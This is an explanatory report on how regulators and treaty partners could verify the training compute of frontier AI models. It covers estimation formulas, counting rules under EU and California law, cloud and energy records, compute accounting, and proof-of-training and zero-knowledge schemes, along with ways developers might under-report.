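# Verifying how much compute was used to train a frontier AI model

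## What is being verified, and how is training compute counted?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Training a large language model can take more than 10^25 FLOP. Legislators use training compute because it tends to rise with a model's abilities, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is an imperfect measure of ability because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level. Laws in the European Union and California nonetheless contain a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies.

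The developer supplies the figure for training compute, and anyone else who wants to rely on it has to check it. Writers on the subject call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) applies these terms to states. The prover tries to show credibly that it is keeping an agreement, and the verifier examines whatever information it can get. In many agreements each state would play both roles. Under a domestic law, the prover is a company and the verifier is a regulator.

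### Who needs the number

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The provider can challenge the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU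 can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Companies that modify someone else's model also need to count compute, because they take on a provider's obligations if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission's guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. This is one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough marker for a general-purpose model.

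*California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Including integer operations matters a little because some training methods replace floating-point arithmetic with simpler operations, which a count of FLOP alone might miss. The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to review the statute's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider "external verifiability", among other factors, with the aim of finding definitions that someone other than the developer can check.

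Harack and colleagues discuss a hypothetical treaty that would make it infeasible to create models beyond a certain size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or in training compute. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work, and that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Under these assumptions, the party being verified would not simply hand over its files, so the verifier's job would be much harder than a regulator's.

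### Two ways to reach a total

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two methods of estimating training compute. The European Commission lets providers use either.

The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × duration × utilisation

Peak speed is the rate in FLOP/s on the chip's data sheet, and duration is in seconds. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. It is always well short of 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

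The European Commission gives a worked example for an unnamed language model whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. With a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP at 60%.

The parameter method ignores the machines and starts from the model:

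training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or about 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how the error depends on the model's intermediate results and on its parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 operations per parameter. If the developer freezes some parameters, so that they are used in the calculation but never change, those parameters need about 4 operations per token instead of 6. Only "active" parameters are counted because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token.

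Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, illustrates both methods. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues, and dividing that by 6 × 405 billion gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. The formula leaves out the model's attention mechanism, which uses more compute as the text the model reads at once gets longer. The omission has little effect here because most of Llama's training examples were about 8,000 tokens long and only about 5% of the training used very long ones (131,000 tokens). A detailed calculation that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

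On the hardware side, Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak close to 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision that is standard in training. The cluster therefore had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Reaching 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 67 continuous days at 40% utilisation, 134 days at 20%, and 45 days at 60%. If a verifier knew the size of the cluster and the dates of the run but could only place utilisation between 20% and 60%, their estimates of training compute would vary threefold.

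The hardware figure can also be wrong if it assumes the wrong numerical precision. Chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who trained in 8-bit but reported the 16-bit peak would halve its total without changing any other input.

The hardware method is easier for a verifier to apply because public information and cloud companies' records can reveal roughly how many chips a developer had, whereas the parameter method requires the model's design and the size of its training data, which are trade secrets. However, the hardware method gives only a total for each chip, so it can't assign operations to stages of training as the parameter method can. It also misses work done outside the developer's cluster. For example, if a developer pays another company to run a closed model and trains on the output, that company's chips don't appear in the developer's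 logs.

### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which operations count as training a particular model. The AI Act uses the term "cumulative" compute, and a recital lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. This leaves much undefined, and three documents differ on what to count.

Erben and colleagues include a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives a few specific rules but no general test. The European Commission asks providers to include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities" and then lists exceptions. Its guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base enforcement on their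 interpretation of the Act. The JRC study is outside advice, and the Commission took the opposite position on synthetic data.

| Compute spent on | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Out, if the data could serve other models | No rule | In, unless the data are public |
| Training a separate teacher model | Out | No rule | Out |
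| Models merged into one | Shared base once, plus each model's own further training | All in, if the developer then trains the result as one model | All in |
| Reused weights as a starting point | Largest contributing model only | No separate rule | All in |
| Abandoned branches and experiments | Out | Out | Out |
| Permitted imprecision | Minor items totalling under 20% need no detailed tracking | Approximations that change the total by under 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |

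Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates to train another model or to train itself further. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to update a model's parameters and 3 × 10^24 to generate a private, reusable dataset for it. The Commission's rule counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is over the EU threshold, while the JRC study's rule counts only the 8 × 10^24, which leaves it under. The Commission's rule also includes rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. But if the developer publishes the dataset, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, which looks like an easy way to get back under the threshold. The Commission justifies this exception by saying that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Erben and colleagues have a similar concern about all synthetic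 data, since an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text or how many drafts its developer discarded.

The choice of counting rule matters far more for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and learns from how well they scored. The JRC study gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating a single move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the self-play because the positions depended on the program's state at that moment and would be worth much less to any other model. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to include it too. The choice of rule used to matter less for language models, because pre-training on ordinary text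 dominated the total, but the JRC study notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Neither the JRC study nor the Commission adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Erben and colleagues would add the compute used to run the teacher when it produces signals tailored to the student. Even so, a student can stay below the threshold while inheriting a good deal of capability from a teacher far above it.

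Counts differ most when developers merge or reuse models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule requires adding them up, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The JRC study proposes counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, on the grounds that such a combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already had. The study acknowledges that developers could use this rule to hide compute and that regulators might then have to go back to adding.

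All three documents count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and exclude abandoned experiments. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission also exclude recomputation, where a chip repeats a calculation instead of storing the result.

These exclusions are reasonable as measures of what went into a model, but they are hard for a verifier to apply. A chip working on an abandoned experiment may do the same arithmetic as one working on the final model, so a count of operations cannot show whether the developer later used the result. Erben and colleagues recognize this problem and advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques, though their own rule excludes several.

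The Commission's 30% margin adds further uncertainty, because a provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 10^25.

### "This run used X" and "nothing else contributed"

A developer can give a verifier more than a single number. Harack and colleagues list training plans, training transcripts and the models themselves among the things a verifier might examine. A training plan describes the data, settings and code for a run before it starts. A training transcript is the record of the completed run, including the data, the settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A proof of training is evidence sufficient to show that a given transcript produced a given model, for instance because someone repeated parts of the run and got the same results.

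Harack and colleagues frame the verifier's question as whether the prover's declarations are "correct and complete". To check correctness, the verifier can test a disclosed claim, such as "this run used X", against the transcript, the chips and the finished model. Completeness is a separate claim that nothing else contributed, so it concerns everything the developer has not disclosed.

A declaration can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a developer might declare a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and provide a transcript in which every step checks out. The developer says the run began from the weights of a small earlier model, but an undeclared run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP produced those weights. The true total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold, and the only false line in the transcript is the one about where the weights came from. The missing compute could equally have gone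 into generating private training data on another cluster.

Erben and colleagues also distinguish providers that under-report a run from providers that never declare one. For the second group there is no transcript to inspect, so the verifier has to start by finding out who owns enough chips, where the chips are and how they have been used.

A verifier can seldom see all of the hardware. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect system covers only 80% of the prover's chips, and they answer that it depends on the political reasons for the agreement. It also depends on the size of the fleet. In July 2024, xAI had a single cluster of 100,000 H100s running. An unseen 20% of that cluster would be 20,000 chips, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, those chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

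## Can a declared figure be checked from records and outside estimates?

Harack and colleagues describe aggregate, approximate measures of compute as "relatively mature". That seems fair for telling a run of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26. A regulator can do so from the developer's paperwork, cloud companies' bills and electricity data, without installing anything in a data centre. Enforcing a legal threshold requires more precision, because a developer slightly over it could appear to be under it by understating its compute by a small amount, which is hard to detect from these sources.

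### Comparing the developer's own figures

The simplest check that Erben and colleagues propose is to make the developer calculate its total by both the hardware method and the parameter method, and compare the results. A developer that wanted to under-report would have to invent two figures that agree with each other and with whatever else it has disclosed. The AI Act already requires providers to document their training compute, training time and energy use, and it lets the Commission ask for details, so this check needs no new powers.

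Even when the developer is honest, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2, according to Erben and colleagues. They treat a mismatch as evidence of non-compliance only when it is implausibly large, meaning more than a factor of 10. Suppose a model used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold. If the developer declares 9.5 × 10^24 and the regulator's hardware estimate matches the true figure, the gap is a factor of 2, which the developer can attribute to the difference in methods. Even a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, declared as 9.5 × 10^24, would stay within the factor of 10. The mismatch alone wouldn't prove much, but the regulator could still ask the developer to justify its inputs.

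A developer that cheats carefully would leave no gap between the two methods' results. If the cluster achieved 40% utilisation, the developer could record 20% and report half the actual number of training tokens. Both methods would then give half the true total. Erben and colleagues accept that their check can't detect this kind of fraud, because the regulator is only comparing the provider's statements with one another. Direct verification would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware. The comparison can still catch honest errors, such as a forgotten stage of training or the wrong peak speed.

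The hardware figure relies on utilisation logs, but current tools can't measure each program's utilisation separately when several share a chip. If a chip trains one model with 16-bit numbers while running another with faster 8-bit ones, the log shows a single combined percentage. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest number format in such cases. This can overstate the total, which they consider safer than understating it.

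### Records that someone else holds

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing and for monitoring performance. A regulator could use these records to work out what kind of job a customer was running. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, used for a long period, point to a large training run. The cloud company can also use the records to estimate the run's size, either by applying the hardware formula to the rented chips with an assumed utilisation or, more precisely, by using data traffic within and between the chips.

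Both calculations give only an upper bound on the compute used to train a model, because they cover everything the customer could have computed. They can show that a developer stayed below a threshold, but not that it crossed one. For example, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days at 60% utilisation could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer with no other chips can't have crossed the EU threshold in that time. With 20,000 chips, the upper bound rises to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the records can't show whether the developer crossed it.

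Cloud records usually come from a company other than the developer, but Google, for example, both develops models and runs a cloud. A determined developer could also split a training run between several cloud companies so that none of them has records of the whole run. The EU would also need either to enforce its law abroad or to get help from other governments, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to support their own declarations. This would suit a developer that is truthfully below the threshold, but a developer that is hiding something would not ask for the records.

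A verifier can also estimate chip-hours from electricity use, by dividing the energy a training run used by the power each chip draws, and put the result into the hardware formula. The energy data must be detailed enough to separate the run from everything else in the building, and the verifier still has to assume a utilisation. The two sources that Erben and colleagues mention, the AI Act's technical documentation and corporate environmental reports, also come from the companies being checked. The check is much stronger if the verifier can read a meter that the developer doesn't control.

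### How outside estimates have fared

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute. The link is loose for a single model, so its scores are not a reliable way to infer how much compute was used to train it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that a model's capabilities have become only loosely related to its training compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and other later training. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capabilities index, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5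 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. To estimate compute from capabilities, someone would have to know how much of each score came from reinforcement learning and how efficient that training was. An estimate based on pretraining loss avoids this difficulty but leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. This gives a rare chance to compare outside estimates with a developer's statement. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov explained which assumptions might have been wrong:

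| Assumption | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Size of cluster, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Total from the parameter formula | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov's estimate depends partly on utilisation when serving customers because it draws on the cost of running a model and Anthropic's probable profit margin. No single revision is large, but together they reduce the total by a factor of about 4 because the formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, which also depends on the number of parameters.

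Nesov adjusted the estimate to fit Anthropic's statement after the two disagreed, which matters more to a verifier than how far off the estimate was. The adjustment was reasonable, since Anthropic knows what it did, but an estimate whose inputs can vary this much could also be adjusted to fit a false statement. The disclosure is also imprecise, because "most" allows exceptions, and Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, who cites a clarification on Twitter, the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A total under the European Commission's rule would also have to include private synthetic data.

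In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public dataset of notable models, projected that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its more cautious scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one. It had estimated that only one model, xAI's Grok-3, was above that threshold by February 2025. These counts cover the whole industry, so Kaplan's statement about one company isn't enough to tell which scenario is closest, and the counts can't be used as error bars for particular Claude models. The dataset is also incomplete, with a known training compute figure for only 44 of the 70 notable base models that Epoch AI counted for 2023.

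### Making the chip-hours add up

All of these checks test whether the total for one model is plausible. Compute accounting instead tracks what the chips were doing the whole time. If a data centre had a million chip-hours available and the developer's declared jobs explain 800,000 of them, the developer has to account for the other 200,000. This helps test the harder claim that nothing else contributed to the model, at least for data centres the verifier knows about.

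*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two states that distrust each other might check a declared figure. One state, the prover, declares its workloads. The other, the verifier, has some of them re-executed on a separate cluster that both sides have physically secured, to see whether they give the declared results. Power meters and similar sensors in the main data centre provide an estimate of how much computing took place there, which the verifier compares with the total of the declared workloads. This comparison catches a developer that passes re-execution by declaring a real but smaller job.

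The weak point is the conversion between operations and chip time. For example, a developer might declare a job that kept its chips busy for 1,000 hours at 30% utilisation. If good engineers could have run the same job at 50%, it needed only 600 hours, and the developer could have used the other 400 for something else. The verifier therefore has to estimate the best utilisation a workload could reach on a given cluster and the power it would draw. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, and they expect that developers could get around sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on this and other problems.

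Duplicated operations complicate the sum further. When a chip repeats a calculation during training, the Commission leaves the repeat out of the model's legal total, but the repeat still takes up chip time and electricity. The accounts therefore need to include it, or an honest developer will appear to have unexplained activity. But if the verifier accepts any amount of claimed duplication, a dishonest developer can use the claim to hide a second job. Baker and colleagues outline options for accounting in this situation. Under any of them, the verifier needs some evidence that the repeats took place. The final model doesn't provide that evidence, because a repeated calculation gives the same answer as the original.

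Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a version that relies on company records and auditors. They have a different goal, which is to slow AI development by moving compute away from work that makes models more capable. They therefore need to know what share of a company's chips is used for each kind of work.

Each company would keep a database of all its compute, measured in GPU-hours (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip). Every entry would give the type of chip and the time window. Entries for research jobs would also name the owner, include the code and datasets, and link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. Entries for running a finished model would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. That last field would also help an auditor check a threshold, because it would help them find private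 synthetic data that belongs in a model's total compute.

The company would then convert all its chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the entries by whether the work improves capabilities, and the company would estimate how much compute stood idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle, with small shares for safeguards and other work. The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities group. A third-party auditor would verify the breakdown.

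Dean and Larsen consider this basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure is a forecast of what audits could achieve, not a result from one. Because the disclosure divides up GPU-hours, the 6% is best understood as the share of GPU-hours that might be missing or in the wrong category, not as the error in any model's training compute. To calculate training compute, an auditor would have to find all the entries that contributed to the model and multiply by utilisation, which brings back the uncertainty of the hardware method.

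### How much computing fits inside a 6% error

A company running 100,000 H100-class chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A 6% error would be 13 million chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which could hide the training of a model well over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the auditor would need to reduce the error to about 3%. A hidden run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to rule out at this scale, because it would use almost a third of the total.

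An honest company's mistakes would probably be scattered over thousands of small jobs rather than concentrated in training one model. A dishonest company could use the whole margin for one purpose, so the 6% matters as a limit on what it could conceal.

Some fleets are far larger than the one in this example. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of it was spent on H100-equivalents at an assumed $3 an hour, it would have bought about 3.3 billion chip-hours, 15 times as many as in the example. Six per cent of that would be about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation. At twice the price it would be 1.4 × 10^26, still over California's threshold. Because the thresholds are fixed, the same percentage error matters more as companies grow.

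Anthropic has already published a simple breakdown of its own compute use. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and that research done by AI itself used about 12%, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These are the company's own estimates for a single week, and a reader would need to know the total to convert the shares into FLOP. If Anthropic had produced them under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the audit error could have been as large as the whole safety category.

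Anthropic said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they could monitor measures like these. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with such evaluators, and he proposed that legislation include audits and embedded evaluators. An evaluator with access to the workload logs could do much more than compare two formulas.

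The public might not see much of the result, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how this worked for the related question of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an independent evaluator, had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A foreign government reading the assessment would still have to trust METR for much of it.

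## Can a developer prove that a declared training run produced the model?

A proof of training would let a verifier check the training run directly and calculate the compute from the transcript, rather than rely on an auditor's summary. Researchers have tested this on models of up to about 2 billion parameters, roughly 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

### Re-running a random sample

The usual method is to re-execute randomly chosen parts of the run. It has four steps:

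1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training. It gives the verifier a cryptographic commitment to the data, the settings and all the checkpoints. This is a short string that fixes the files without revealing them, so the verifier can detect any later substitution.
2. The verifier chooses segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next.
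3. The verifier, or a data centre that both sides trust, loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the training with the declared data and settings.
4. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment. It also checks that the last checkpoint matches the finished model.

The developer has to commit to a record of the run before it learns which segments the verifier will re-run. Otherwise it could do those segments honestly and make up the rest. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run, including the architecture, the settings and the data.

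Suppose a run has 1,000 equal segments and the verifier re-runs 50 of them, chosen at random. This uses 5% of the original compute. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, that is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s nearly two months at 40% utilisation. If 5% of the segments are false, the verifier has about a 92% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^50). If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 5%, and the verifier would have to re-run 920 segments to raise it to 92%.

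One false segment in a thousand could conceal a switch to weights from an undeclared run, which might have used any amount of compute. Random sampling is good at catching widespread fabrication but is poor at catching a switch confined to one segment.

### From proof-of-learning to training transcripts

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, to settle disputes over who owns a model. The owner reports a series of checkpoints, and the verifier retrains between a few of them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (2023) that the scheme only had to withstand cheats who used less compute than the original run. A developer evading a compute threshold, however, has used more compute than it declares.

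*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to rules on training. The developer would keep a training transcript for every model, and the verifier would match the transcripts to snapshots of the weights that the chips had saved. Re-running a transcript should produce the matching snapshot, and no other valid transcript should produce it. Without that second condition, a developer could present a different transcript that reaches the same weights with less compute, and declare the lower total. The paper defined this problem but didn't solve it.

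Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs little enough compute to apply to every segment. They used the fact that a language model briefly overfits to the data it has just trained on, predicting it better than comparable text it has never seen. The verifier can therefore take 1% of the data from each segment, run it through the neighbouring checkpoints and see whether the improvement appears at the right one. The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, and the verifier re-executes only the segments that look suspicious.

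The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models, although it seemed weaker near the end of training. When the researchers secretly left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's declared data, the 1% sample was enough to reveal even the 5% omission.

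For a compute threshold, the more important lie is training on extra data without declaring it. The overfitting test can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't have the extra text. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to one of GPT-2's segments, the test showed nothing unusual, but the weights moved noticeably further than in other segments, which would lead a verifier to re-run that one. They acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments and escape notice. This seems tolerable for a threshold, because adding 50% to one segment in 18 raises the total by less than 3%, and a developer that added data throughout the run would probably fail when the verifier re-ran a few random segments.

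Other researchers had already shown that developers could forge transcripts that the early schemes would accept. Choi and colleagues say their protocol catches all the published attacks, but they offer no guarantee against new ones.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more recent method that records every update instead of relying on occasional checkpoints. A program running alongside training takes a compact fingerprint of the weights and the data at each update, links the fingerprints into a chain and replays some updates at random. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. They designed the method for checking claims in research papers, and their faster version assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a disguised program running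 on its own machines, which would be a lot to assume about a state with a capable intelligence service.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

Even if a developer declares a training run honestly, repeating it may not give exactly the same result. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. If a chip kept only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice would give 1,000, because rounding would remove the 0.4 each time. Adding the two 0.4s together first would give 0.8, and the total would round to 1,001.

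Types of GPU differ in their number of processing units and amount of fast memory, so they divide up the same matrix multiplication differently and add the pieces in different orders. This causes tiny rounding differences that grow over a long run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows that the differences between GPU types persist even with the same software, the same random seed and the settings meant to make training repeatable.

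The verifier therefore has to accept an approximate match. Choi and colleagues measure the gap between the repeated and reported weights relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Honest developers fail if the tolerance is too tight, but a loose tolerance lets a dishonest developer make changes that fit within it in every segment. A tolerance also makes commitments less useful. Changing a single bit of a checkpoint completely changes its hash (the short string computed from it), so the verifier can't just compare hashes and needs the full weights.

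Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance at small scale. The trainer computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each intermediate operation. Most hardware differences affect only the extra digits, so rounding erases them. Occasionally the results from two GPUs fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever this could happen, and the auditor copies those decisions.

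The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for ResNet-50, an image-recognition model with 23 million parameters, and for a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The two sides could therefore compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds where the runs diverged, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the original proof-of-learning method would need more than 140 times as much storage as this one to achieve a low error rate.

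The auditor in this scheme repeats the whole run, though, which would be very expensive for a frontier model. The extra digits would also slow training, since frontier developers use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers that chips can process faster. The GPT-2 model in the experiment was also much smaller than a frontier model. Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,500 times as many parameters.

### Proving the steps without revealing them

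Re-execution requires the developer to show somebody its data, weights and code. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system for proving that a developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. Proving one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, took Kaizen about 15 minutes according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), or 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues. A frontier run can have 100,000 steps or more, each far larger than a step for VGG-11.

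Liang and colleagues get much faster proofs by proving only how a finished model performs. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Because the proof doesn't cover training, proving time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, and the proof can't verify training compute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates this kind of proof from those that cover every training update, but researchers call both "proof of training", so a regulator would need to ask which one it was getting.

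In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove the training steps of a frontier model. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing techniques would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Their design reduces the cost mainly by proving only a random sample of the arithmetic. It also checks the floating-point operations the chips performed, whereas earlier systems converted the model to a different kind of arithmetic and proved that instead.

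Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of a training step. During training, it commits to six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. A network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic between machines, provides a separate record. The auditor commits to a random seed in advance but reveals it only after the developer's record is final. The seed determines which steps and numbers the auditor checks, so neither side can adjust its choices afterwards.

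The developer then produces three kinds of proof:

- An opening proof shows that one real training step, on data chosen by the auditor, followed the committed specification.
- Step proofs show that sampled parts of the run match the commitments and the network record.
- A running total of FLOP accompanies the step proofs, and a proof fails if the total exceeds a ceiling that the developer published before training.

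The running total is the part that would enforce a compute threshold. To exceed the ceiling unnoticed, a developer would have to use a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that each of these is easy to detect. The weights of a larger model wouldn't match the committed shape, and extra steps would produce extra network traffic. If the developer trained on twice the declared data, checking the inputs at seven random steps would reveal it 99% of the time. With 10% extra data, the same detection rate would require checking 49 steps. They estimate that this narrower audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

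So far, this is mostly a design on paper:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable slows training by 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s |
| Committing to intermediate results adds 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for optimised code; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| The total slowdown for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 2–10% | Extrapolated from the two figures above |
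| A broad set of proofs would cost about $326,000 on a $100 million run | Estimated |
| A deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months | Forecast, which would mean mid-2029 |

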